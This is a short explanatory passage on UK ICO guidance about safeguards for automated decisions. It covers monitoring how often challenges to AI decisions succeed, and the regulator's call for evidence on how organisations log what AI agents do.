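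The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) also advises organisations to monitor how often people succeed in challenging automated decisions, since frequent reversals may indicate a problem with the AI. As with second reviews, rare reversals are weak evidence that the AI is working well unless the catch rate has been measured.

The UK guidance may still change. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the regulator had also asked for evidence about AI agents, including how organisations log what agents do, for use in a statutory code.
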